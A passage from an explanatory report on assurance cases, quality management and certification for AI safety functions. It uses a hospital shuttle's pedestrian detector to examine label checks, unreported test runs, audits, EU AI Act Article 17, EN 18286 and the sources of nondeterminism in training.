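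*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that could make such rebuilding easier. Each piece of evidence has its own Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, runnable code and the code's output. The notebook records the data and model versions behind the evidence, and an outside assessor can use the notebooks to validate the case. The paper illustrates the tool on traffic-sign images with wrong labels but reports no trial with real assessors.

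### Checking the labels

Jöckel and colleagues want test data to meet three conditions: nobody used the data during development, the inputs represent the intended use, and the labels are correct. People can easily overlook the third condition because they take the labels as facts.

In the shuttle's films, a label might give the last moment at which braking would still save the pedestrian. If the labelling firm put that moment half a second too late, the developer would count some detections as successes even though they came too late to save the pedestrian, since the shuttle travels nearly 3 metres in half a second at 20 km/h. If the firm made this error throughout, an assessor would see it after relabelling a dozen films. Whoever relabels the films shouldn't see the original labels, because they might simply copy the firm's judgement.

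Occasional labelling errors are harder to exclude. If an assessor relabels 300 films chosen at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 label in 100 is wrong. But the developer's claim concerns 1 encounter in 1,000, and a wrong label could still conceal a miss among the other 2,700 films. A single miss in 3,000 encounters would lower the confidence in the claim from 95% to about 80%. Relabelling all 3,000 films would take 100 hours at two minutes each, which seems justified for a system that could run someone over.

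Software can help direct the search for wrong labels. Jöckel and colleagues use confident learning, which compares the labels with a model's predictions and flags those that are probably wrong so that people can check and revise them. That model shouldn't be the one under test. If the developer used version 2.3, the search would mostly turn up labels that counted against version 2.3. Wrong labels that matched its misses would stay as they were, and nearly every correction would improve its score.

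### Checking the tools and the people

The assessor could test the counting script by blanking out the detector's output for 20 films and seeing whether the script reports 20 more misses. They should also compare the number of films the script opened with the number in the folder. If the skipped films all came from the camera used on wet days, the test record would not cover rain. Bloomfield and colleagues list flaws in test equipment and in the test process as defeaters, and suggest validating the test approach and auditing the tests.

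It is harder to check that people follow a process than that a script does. *Functional Safety Management* (Automation World, 2011), written by two staff of the certification company Underwriters Laboratories (UL), explains how UL audits makers of safety equipment. The auditors compare the maker's documents with a standard's requirements on matters such as competence, independence and change management. They then question staff to find out whether the documents are accurate and whether people follow them. The visit usually takes one to three days, and UL repeats the audit every three years.

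The article is UL's own account of a service it sells, and it contains no figures on how many faults the auditors find or miss. UL also carries out a gap analysis before the audit, which prepares the customer and reduces the number of faults the audit finds. That helps a developer improve, but it makes a clean audit weaker evidence of how the developer normally works. Three years is also a long interval for a company that retrains its model every month.

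Interviews are more useful when the assessor asks about a particular event. For example, the assessor might ask the technician who installed version 2.4 what he would do if an engineer handed him a newer model on a Friday afternoon. If he has never heard of the change procedure, a signed copy in the quality manual is very weak evidence that staff follow it.

A second signature alone does not make a review independent. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the technical and organisational independence required between developers and verifiers depends on how critical the system is. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. An earlier paper, *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), warns that self-assessment makes a case "self-righteous" and weakens confidence in it. A reviewer who has approved all of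 the last 40 releases may lack independence or may work with a very good team, so the assessor should read the review comments before drawing a conclusion.

### Looking for tests that nobody reported

Suppose the team trained 20 versions of the detector, ran each on the 3,000 test films and reported only the one with no misses. If every version had a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, each would have about a 5% chance of missing nothing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would miss nothing would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real chance would be lower, because several versions would tend to miss the same difficult films, but it could still be many times the 5% that a reader would infer from the reported test.

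This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer may think of the first 19 runs as practice, or may rerun a test after two misses because the camera lens was dirty in those films. The assessor needs to know about those films to judge whether the dirty lens was a good reason for the rerun, since lenses get dirty on the real route too.

The assessor has to look for runs missing from the test record in other sources, such as the usage logs of the computers that run the tests and the cloud provider's bills. Gaps in the numbering of test reports can also point to missing runs. If the case cites report 14, the assessor can ask to see the other 13, which an honest developer with good records can produce in an afternoon.

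Failures found after testing also need follow-up. For each one, the assessor can ask what staff changed and whether they looked for the same fault elsewhere. If staff found two training films in the test folder and deleted them, someone still needs to explain how the films got there.

### Keeping up with changes

A presumption that was true when the assessor checked it can become false after a change. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the developer to update and approve the assurance case at the end of each change. They also note that updating a fleet gradually may leave several versions in use at once. If the hospital bought three shuttles and the developer updated them a week apart, "the shuttle runs version 2.3" could be true of one and false of the other two. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends naming the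 system and model versions in the top-level claim. This would at least let readers see when such a case is out of date.

Some of the records can be informal. Bloomfield and colleagues accept the minutes of regular safety meetings as possible evidence that staff look for changes. Minutes can be more convincing than a written procedure because they show whether people attended the meetings.

### Where the presumptions sit in the case

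Some presumptions are stated in assumption nodes. Writing "the labels are correct" in such a node is not evidence that they are, but it shows the assessor what to check. Presumptions in context nodes are easier to miss. A context node that reads "Detector version 2.3, threshold 0.6" looks like a description, but the argument fails if the detector on the shuttle uses a threshold of 0.8.

Presumptions about the developer's processes are better stated as side-claims, because the author then has to support them. The shuttle's twelve-claim argument has side-claims about the identity of the model, the separation of the test films and the count of misses. No claim covers the testers' competence, though, and while Claim 8 relies on a log of test runs, no claim states that the log is complete.

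The author can add these gaps to the diagram as defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the author to have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual risk by the time the case is finished. Refuted defeaters can stay in the file, usually hidden, so that a later evaluator with the same doubt can see the answer.

Other presumptions are not stated in the case, sometimes because the developer followed a standard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how an auditor can check every document a safety standard demands and still not find the argument for why those documents show safety. The people who wrote the standard may have assumed that safety functions are fairly simple, which is not true of a neural network that detects pedestrians.

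An author may also leave evidence out because the reader already trusts the developer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that such a reader may accept a claim without further documents. This could be sensible between two departments that have worked together for years. But the hospital's next safety manager will inherit the case without that trust, so the author should at least write the presumption down.

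Adler and Klaes also describe using safety performance indicators to check after deployment whether claims and assumptions are true. Their examples are mostly about the operating environment, but the method can also check some presumptions about process. For example, the shuttle could send the identifiers of its model and settings to the operator's computer each morning, and the computer could compare them with those in the test report. This check would have detected version 2.4 on its first day.

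### One fault under many claims

All eight leaves of the shuttle's argument cite records, which the developer may keep on one server. If a script swapped the folder names of versions 2.3 and 2.4 during a move to a new server, the trial results, development history and release approvals would all be attributed to the wrong version. The diagram would not reveal this shared dependence, because it shows each leaf with its own support.

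If two pumps share a power supply, both stop when it fails. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies the idea to assurance cases and warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other or share a common cause.

Shared records can also create false agreement. A reviewer may be reassured that the test report and the development log both list version 2.3, but if both numbers came from the same folder name, they would match even if that name were wrong. It can still be reasonable to use the same evidence for more than one claim. In *Ethical Assurance*, a single equality impact assessment supports two claims about a project, but a reviewer shouldn't count it as two independent reasons.

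Adelard's single claim about trustworthiness makes the shared dependence explicit, but a busy reviewer may overlook one box at the edge of a large diagram. The reviewer should probably spend more time on that box than on any other process claim, because a doubt about it affects every branch.

The developer can also reduce the dependence itself. On the day of the test, it could give the hospital a copy of the model's identifier and the list of films. A university could count the misses from the raw films with its own script. Neither step takes much effort, and a mix-up on the developer's server would no longer go unnoticed.

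### Do assessors reach the same verdict?

Two assessors who carry out all these checks may still disagree about the case as a whole. Adler and Klaes, of the Fraunhofer software-engineering institute in Germany, report on discussions in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Its workshop included people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Adler and Klaes write that different auditors would ideally always reach the same result on the same case, but that there are no objective criteria for when a case is acceptable. They mention a published British framework from Zenzic that defines how to assess a safety case but not the conditions for accepting it.

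This concern came from a workshop discussion, and nobody there measured how often auditors disagree. It is still plausible, because auditing a case for an AI safety function takes expertise in both safety assurance and data science, and Adler and Klaes say that people with a rich background in both are extremely rare. A data scientist might reject the shuttle's case because only 20 employees appear in the films, while a safety engineer might overlook that and reject it because nobody considered what happens when the camera fails.

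Assessors should find it easier to agree on the process checks. Two people who compute the identifier of the same file will get the same answer, and two people who look for report 13 should agree on whether it is there. They could still disagree about how much a missing report matters. A checklist would reduce that disagreement, and Adler and Klaes accept that checklists can be faster and cheaper, but two assessors using the same checklist would also miss the same things.

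Whether assessors agree also depends on what the developer lets each of them see. Adler and Klaes describe a conflict between safety and intellectual property, because a supplier may want to hide the details of its part of the case. If the labelling firm refuses to release its working files, one assessor may accept its certificate while another refuses to sign.

### What the UK proposes for the quality of assurers

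The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants more independent firms to check AI systems. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the AI assurance market had over 524 companies in 2024 and was worth about £1.01 billion, but the quality of what they sell is unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them.

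DSIT considered three ways to improve quality:

| Route | What someone would check | DSIT's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The skills of the individual assessor | It needs training and qualifications that hardly exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as performance testing or a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and may suggest a consensus on method that doesn't exist |
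| Accreditation | The competence, impartiality and consistency of the firm | Few suitable standards exist |

The paper favours the professional route for now but argues that a regulated professional body would be premature. For the shuttle, the professional route would give the hospital some information about the person who signed the assessment, but process certification would be better evidence of whether that person's method of relabelling films was sound.

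DSIT's list of what assurers need to see includes training data, arrangements for managing changes after deployment, and documents about how the system is managed and governed. An assessor would need much the same material to check the eight presumptions. DSIT says that developers may refuse access on commercial grounds or may have no established practice for storing the information. An outsider may struggle to tell which is the case, and a developer with poor records has a good reason to claim confidentiality.

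In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to take the work forward. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Chartered Quality Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the products due in the first year, including a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on access to information. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, describes these products in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* as building blocks for a later certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditing.

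In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an official of ICAEW, the accountants' institute, says that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, though people still debate whether it is sufficient. Better training and access should make assessors less likely to overlook a bad label or an unreported test. But the consortium's first-year products don't include criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two well-trained assessors could still find the same faults in the shuttle's case and disagree about whether to let the shuttle run.

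## What do standards and laws require of quality management for AI?

The shuttle's developer can take most of its rules for keeping records and training testers from published standards. From December 2027, EU law will start to require a quality management system (QMS) for high-risk AI. Some requirements apply to a whole organisation, some to the way a team develops a product, and some to the argument that the product is safe.

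### Organisation, process and case

ISO 9001 is a quality-management standard for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. Neither sets performance limits for a product, such as how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

IEC 61508 is an engineering standard for safety-related electronic systems in many industries. ISO 26262 is one for road vehicles, and DO-178C is one for aircraft software. Each standard gives a function a grade, usually called an integrity level, based on the function's risk. Developers must do more reviews and tests for a high-grade function, such as braking, than for a low-grade one.

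UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles. "We're not standardizing the product," its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers may use any sensors they like, but they must follow the standard's method for explaining why the vehicle is safe. The first edition, from 2020, has 281 pages, most of which list things a developer might forget, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a fresh black road. Koopman says developers need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle.

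| Requirement on | Standards | What an assessor might ask about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the developer control the versions of everything it makes? |
| The development process | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, DO-178C | Did the team analyse the hazards, set a limit on misses and test against it? |
| The case for the product | UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 | Does the record of 3,000 encounters support the limit of 1 in 1,000? |

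ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, does not fit neatly into this grouping because it both requires an assurance argument and describes how to manage the development of the AI system and its data sets.

### How the standards rely on each other

According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), ISO 26262 requires a quality management system (QMS) that meets a standard such as ISO 9001 or the car industry's IATF 16949, and IEC 61508 also requires a QMS. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer should already have one.

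Someone who assesses the shuttle's development under ISO 26262 may therefore check only that there is a valid ISO 9001 certificate. The assessor then relies on that certificate as evidence of version control, training and internal audit, although a different auditor examined them, perhaps two years earlier and at another office. If the safety case cites only ISO 26262, its reader won't see any of this. Whoever wrote the case may not have thought about it either, so the process presumption comes from how the standards fit together.

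ISO 9001 doesn't itself depend on the other standards, so a company can hold an ISO 9001 certificate without ever writing a safety case.

Standards for the development process also depend on tracing each requirement to the piece of software that implements it, and then testing that piece. This doesn't work well for neural networks, because nobody can point to the part of the shuttle's network that recognises wheelchairs. Locherer and colleagues call this lack of a concrete specification the semantic gap. They warn that a developer's QMS and hazard analysis can meet the older standards without addressing the peculiarities of AI.

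UL 4600 fills some of that gap because it requires the developer to argue for safety, but its arrangements for checking the argument are loose. The developer audits itself and then gets an independent assessment. The assessor may be one of the developer's own employees, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. Nobody issues a special certificate or other public sign that the assessment took place, so the hospital would have to ask the developer for the assessor's report.

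### The thirteen items of Article 17

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system (QMS), with written policies, procedures and instructions. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 17*, an online edition that includes the July 2026 changes, lists thirteen aspects that the QMS must cover at a minimum.

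| Item | What the QMS must cover | What this could mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and the management of modifications | A rule that nobody installs version 2.4 before it has passed a test |
| (b) | Design, design control and design verification | A review of the choice of network and camera |
| (c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | A written training procedure, and checks that engineers followed it |
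| (d) | Examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and how often | A plan for the 3,000 encounters and a date for repeating them |
| (e) | Technical specifications and standards, and other means of compliance where harmonised standards leave gaps | A list of the standards used, with a plan for each gap |
| (f) | Data management, from collection and labelling to storage and retention | The origin of every film, and instructions for the labelling firm |
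| (g) | The risk management system that Article 9 requires | A hazard analysis that includes the missed pedestrian |
| (h) | Monitoring after the system is on the market | A monthly review of near misses on the route |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | The name of the person who contacts the authority if the shuttle injures someone |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | A contact for the hospital's safety manager |
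| (k) | Record-keeping | An archive from which someone could rebuild the test result |
| (l) | Management of resources, including security of supply | A plan for when the camera goes out of production |
| (m) | The responsibilities of managers and staff for everything above | The name of the person who approves each release |

Some of these items match the presumptions behind the shuttle's test record. For example, item (a) deals with uncontrolled changes, and item (f) with films and labels of unknown origin. The record also presumes that the testers are competent, the reviewers are independent, and the script that counts the misses works, but no item specifically covers these. A sensible provider would address all three under quality assurance or resource management, but a less careful one could write something under every heading and still omit them.

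Article 17 also has no numerical threshold for safety and doesn't require an assurance case.

Small companies may have a simpler QMS, as long as it is rigorous enough for their AI systems to comply with the Act. In July 2026 the EU extended this allowance to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal-governance rules in financial law, but items (g), (h) and (i) still apply to them. A provider that already needs a QMS under another EU law, such as the one on medical devices, may add the thirteen aspects to that QMS instead of running a second one.

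### Which AI systems the law covers, and when

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Article 17 of the AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the laws in Annex I, usually as safety components. The EU postponed the original general starting date of 2 August 2026 because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

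Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same type and model. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The shuttle's detector is a safety component under the amended definition, since its failure would endanger people, but Article 17 would probably not bind its developer directly. For products under Section B of Annex I, the EU relies on sector-specific law and applies only a few articles of the AI Act, which don't include Article 17. The law on approving road vehicles was already in Section B, and the Omnibus moved the law on machinery there too. The shuttle would probably come under one of these two laws, depending on how the authorities classify it.

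If they class it as machinery, the developer will still face much of Article 17 through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to that regulation. These must reflect Article 17 and the AI Act's rules on risk, data and monitoring, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The harmonised standard, EN 18286

Item (k) requires "systems and procedures for record-keeping" but does not specify what a good system looks like. European standards are meant to supply such detail. According to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a harmonised standard from one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) and reviews the result. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

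EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. Its draft, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a translation of Article 17 into controls that organisations can put in place and audit. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

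EN 18286 gives companies something definite to work from more than a year before the first deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything," because standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects still have to follow.

In CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286*, "quality" can be understood as compliance with everything that the AI Act requires of providers. ISO 9001 is more concerned with whether an organisation can consistently give its customers what they need. The shuttle's developer could satisfy an ISO 9001 auditor that it delivers what the hospital ordered and still have no procedure for reporting a serious incident to the authorities.

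In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders have good reason to want to know how committees reach their decisions, because a harmonised standard has a legal effect that other standards don't.

### Two kinds of presumption

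That legal effect is the presumption of conformity. Providers that implement EN 18286 are presumed to comply with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from an Irish law firm. An authority would accept that such a provider's QMS complies unless it had grounds to decide otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't implement it has to show in some other way that its QMS complies.

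According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity with the AI Act's requirements on systems extends only to what a harmonised standard, or part of one, covers. EN 18286 covers quality management, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption that its detector is accurate or that its training data are adequate.

A presumption of conformity is different from the process presumptions behind a safety case. Legislators deliberately created the presumption of conformity, under which a company that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the law. A process presumption is usually made by oversight, and a safety claim depends on it.

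Suppose the shuttle's developer meets EN 18286 and has a good change procedure, but a technician ignores the procedure and loads version 2.4. The claim that the shuttle runs version 2.3 is now false. The developer might well keep its presumption of conformity, though, because a single lapse doesn't necessarily mean that the QMS falls short of the standard.

An author who writes "developer complies with EN 18286" in a context node without giving the model's identifier substitutes a legal status for a fact about a file. Haugen's worry about chains of justification that stop at a standard applies here too. When an authority considers compliance with Article 17, the law allows it to stop at EN 18286, but the hospital's safety manager needs to look beyond the standard.

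### Conformity assessment under Annex VII

Before some high-risk systems can go on sale, a notified body must assess them. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out a procedure in which the notified body examines the provider's QMS and the AI system's technical documentation.

For the QMS, the provider submits documents on all thirteen aspects of Article 17, a list of the AI systems that the QMS covers, and a description of how it keeps the QMS effective. The notified body decides whether the QMS satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. The provider must later report any planned change to the QMS or to the list of systems, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the QMS.

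The notified body examines the technical documentation for a particular system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to carry out adequate ones itself. It can see the trained model, including its parameters, only when every other reasonable means of checking has failed. This order seems sensible because, for a product like the shuttle's detector, an assessor would learn more about wrong labels, or about training films in the test set, from the films than from millions of network weights.

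If the system passes, the provider receives a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate names the provider, gives the conclusions and any conditions, and includes the data needed to identify the AI system. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body reviews any later change that could affect compliance and either requires a new assessment or adds a supplement to the certificate.

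After approving the QMS, the notified body keeps it under surveillance through periodic audits. It may also enter the premises where the systems are designed, developed and tested, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII doesn't specify how often audits must take place or how many records the auditors must read.

Each examination can catch faults that the other would miss. An assessor who examined only the QMS might never learn that only 20 employees appear in the shuttle's 3,000 films. One who read only the technical documentation could accept an excellent test report without learning that staff often install untested models.

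Few systems will go through the full Annex VII procedure. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance, may currently need a notified body. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says these systems need one when relevant harmonised standards or common specifications aren't available. Since EN 18286 covers only the QMS, providers of biometric systems will probably need one unless further standards arrive in time.

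### Machinery and the efficient assurance argument

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own procedures. Locherer and colleagues describe the options for safety components that use machine learning, all of which involve a notified body. In a type examination, the notified body examines a sample product and the documents, and the manufacturer then ensures that later units match the sample. In unit verification, the notified body examines the individual machine. Under full quality assurance, it assesses the manufacturer's QMS.

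A company that built a single shuttle might choose unit verification, but one that built 500 would probably prefer one of the other two options, both of which depend heavily on the QMS. A type examination of the first shuttle provides little evidence about the other 499 if the company can't keep track of its model versions.

Locherer and colleagues note that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions assurance arguments, their term for safety cases. They think such an argument is the "missing link" to homologation, the official approval of a product before it goes on sale. Without one, a notified body would receive a large pile of documents and have to work out for itself why they show that the product is safe.

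They want the argument to be efficient, so that an assessor with limited time can see whether the risk is tolerable without testing the complete system. This requires four things:

- The team builds the argument while it develops the system, and reuses tools and methods that it has already qualified.
- The claims are precise enough to measure.
- An outsider can understand and check the models and assumptions.
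- A rigorous chain of reasoning connects each claim to its evidence.

Like Adler and Klaes, they propose safety performance indicators to keep the argument up to date after the product is on sale. One of their examples is a person-detection system that raises an alarm when it misses someone in, say, five frames in a row. To do this, the shuttle would need a second sensor or someone to review the footage, because a detector can't identify its own misses.

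Their warning about standard tests is more immediately useful. Assessors sometimes check a safety sensor by testing whether it detects a specified object, such as a black cylinder. A neural network could learn to detect the cylinder and the rest of a published test catalogue and still be poor at detecting people. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the certification authority could create its own representative test data and keep them secret. For the shuttle, the authority might film a few hundred encounters on the hospital route without telling the developer when.

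Their treatment of the QMS is less convincing. They say that development led by the assurance argument "serves as the basis for a QMS", and match it to design, quality control, data management, risk management, monitoring and record-keeping. They leave out resource management, communication with authorities, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. An assurance argument can include a record that someone approved version 2.3, but the organisation has to appoint that person and give them the power to refuse. Their link to record-keeping is also weak, because counting the people a system misses in service doesn't preserve the list of films used to train it.

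The paper is an analysis of legal texts and earlier research. It doesn't report a trial in which assessors worked with and without an efficient argument, so the hoped-for savings remain unproven. Locherer and colleagues also expect small companies to struggle with the cost of qualified tools and processes.

The paper describes a combined approval under both laws, but under the Omnibus, makers of AI-based machinery will now mainly deal with the Machinery Regulation and the AI requirements that the Commission adds to it. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. The added requirements have to reflect the same articles, so the case for giving assessors a structured argument is as strong as before.

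### Medical devices

ISO 13485 is the international QMS standard for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has built it into federal rules through the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in February 2026. A company that sells an AI X-ray reading tool in Europe and the United States can therefore use one QMS as the foundation for both markets. However, an ISO 13485 certificate doesn't replace an FDA inspection.

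EU law on medical devices is listed in Section A of Annex I, so Article 17 will apply directly to high-risk AI in these products from 2 August 2028. A device maker will normally extend its existing QMS to cover AI. It would already have procedures for documents and suppliers, for example, but might need new ones for labelling images or retraining a model.

The Omnibus also added examination of the QMS and periodic audits to what a notified body must do when assessing such a product. Under the original Act, as Locherer and colleagues describe it, the notified body applied only the parts of Annex VII on data, tests, access to the model and retraining. The change is a substantial addition for quality management, although the recitals present it as a technical correction.

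Other changes may reduce the burden. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules that limit particular AI Act duties, possibly including those under Article 17, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. It must also publish guidelines on combining quality management systems by 1 August 2027. Until then, a device maker can't be sure how much it will have to add to its ISO 13485 system.

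### Aviation

Aviation law is in Section B. When the Commission adopts certain new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management and data. The Omnibus extended this duty to further parts of aviation law. Article 17 is in a different section of the AI Act, so the Commission has no duty to carry it over into aviation, although it does have that duty for machinery.

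This difference is less alarming than it looks, because regulators already approve the organisations that design aircraft, and the Omnibus is supposed to leave aviation's own system of oversight alone. Machine learning is a harder problem for DO-178C, which also relies on tracing requirements to pieces of software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one, but guidance isn't binding as a regulation is.

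### What a certificate attests

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them and BSI's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

| BSI scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI (pilot) | The QMS and technical documentation, following Annex VII, with data and model capabilities where applicable | Preparation for a formal assessment |
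| Performance of language-model applications | One finished application, such as a chatbot, for correct answers, consistency with facts and toxic output | An independent evaluation of the results |
| AI risk management | How well the developer finds and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certificate for the organisation |

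BSI can't yet issue the formal biometric certificate because no authority has designated it as a notified body under the AI Act. The Dutch accreditation council accredited the German firm DEKRA in March to assess the same kinds of biometric system, but DEKRA hasn't announced a designation either.

None of the four schemes would show that the shuttle's detector misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000. The risk-management scheme comes closest to covering the detector and would give the hospital some evidence that the developer takes missed pedestrians seriously. The language-model scheme produces the right kind of evidence, test results for a finished product, but not for products like the detector.

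BSI, which sells validation, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. That extra trust is reasonable only if the buyer knows what the organisation validated. Biometric Update suggests asking what it assessed and against which requirements, who did the work, and what the certificate will be recognised for.

Suppose the shuttle's developer shows the hospital an ISO 9001 certificate. Customers will recognise it as evidence that the developer's management system, for the sites and activities on the certificate, met the requirements of ISO 9001 when a certification body audited it. The hospital should check that the scope includes the team working on the detector, since a certificate could cover a factory that assembles the shuttles and leave out an AI laboratory in another city. The ISO 9001 certificate does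 not identify a version of the detector, whereas the certificate under Annex VII has to identify the AI system.

The auditors also see only a sample. If the developer has 12 products and the auditors choose 3 at random, they have a 1 in 4 chance of looking at the shuttle. For each product they choose, they might pick a few changes and ask who approved them, read a tester's training record, and follow one fault from the first report to its correction. When they find a breach of procedure, the developer usually corrects it and keeps its certificate. The auditors wouldn't normally watch the test films or count the misses.

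Even an audit of every record would not establish whether the detector is safe. Versions 2.3 and 2.4 come from the same certified organisation, so the certificate is the same whichever version the shuttle runs. A developer could also follow its procedures perfectly and still build a poor detector. It might test the detector properly, find 30 misses in 3,000 encounters, file the report correctly, and get a manager's approval for a looser limit of 1 miss in 50 encounters. An auditor could then find all the paperwork in order, although the detector misses people ten times as often as the original limit allows.

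The certificate may still make it somewhat more likely that the detector is good, if rigorous processes lead to better products. In the shuttle's twelve-claim argument, it would fit best under claim 11, that nobody installs a new version until it has passed its own test, because it gives some reason to believe that the developer has a change procedure and generally follows it. The release approvals for the shuttle itself are better evidence, and the hospital can ask for them.

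## Can the development of a machine-learning model be repeated?

If the shuttle's developer follows its written training procedure twice, it will usually get two different detectors. This doesn't matter while the shuttle runs version 2.3, but the developer will want to retrain if the hospital gives its porters new uniforms or opens a new entrance. The author of the safety case then has to decide how much of the evidence about version 2.3 also applies to the new version.

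Manufacturers routinely predict the quality of a product from tests on others made the same way. A factory that has made 10,000 brake discs by the same process, and tested 50 of them until they broke, can predict quite well how strong the next disc will be. Ordinary software is even easier to predict because every copy of a compiled program is the same. Training a neural network is more like making brake discs, since each run can produce a different network, but a developer may train and test only one and never learn how much the others would have differed.

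### Why two training runs differ

Training begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. The computer runs batches of examples through the network, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times. The results can vary between runs for several reasons.

| Source | What changes between runs | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The starting weights, and which parts of the network the software switches off at random during training | Fix the seeds |
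| Data order | The order of the films, and any random cropping or flipping | Fix the seeds and stop parallel loading from reshuffling the films |
| Parallel arithmetic | The order in which the chip adds numbers | Use deterministic operations, which are often slower |
| Hardware and library versions | The method the computer uses for a calculation | Archive the software and keep the same type of chip |
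| Labelling | Where a second labelling team draws the boxes | Freeze the labels and measure how often labellers disagree |
| Undocumented choices | When an engineer stops training, or which saved copy they keep | Write the rule down, preferably as a script |

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) separates algorithmic from implementation causes of differences between training runs. Engineers introduce algorithmic causes, such as random starting weights, to improve training. Implementation causes, such as parallel arithmetic, are by-products of making the software fast.

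The least obvious reason that repeated training runs differ is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) keeps more digits, but it splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Some libraries also time several methods at the start of a run and use the fastest, so the method can change between runs.

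These differences start out tiny, but training can amplify them. Summers and Dinneen found that altering a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent substantially changed a model's performance (cited in Coakley and Gundersen, 2026, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*).

Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers if the hardware changes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives one sequence on an ordinary processor, another on an NVIDIA chip and a third on an Apple one.

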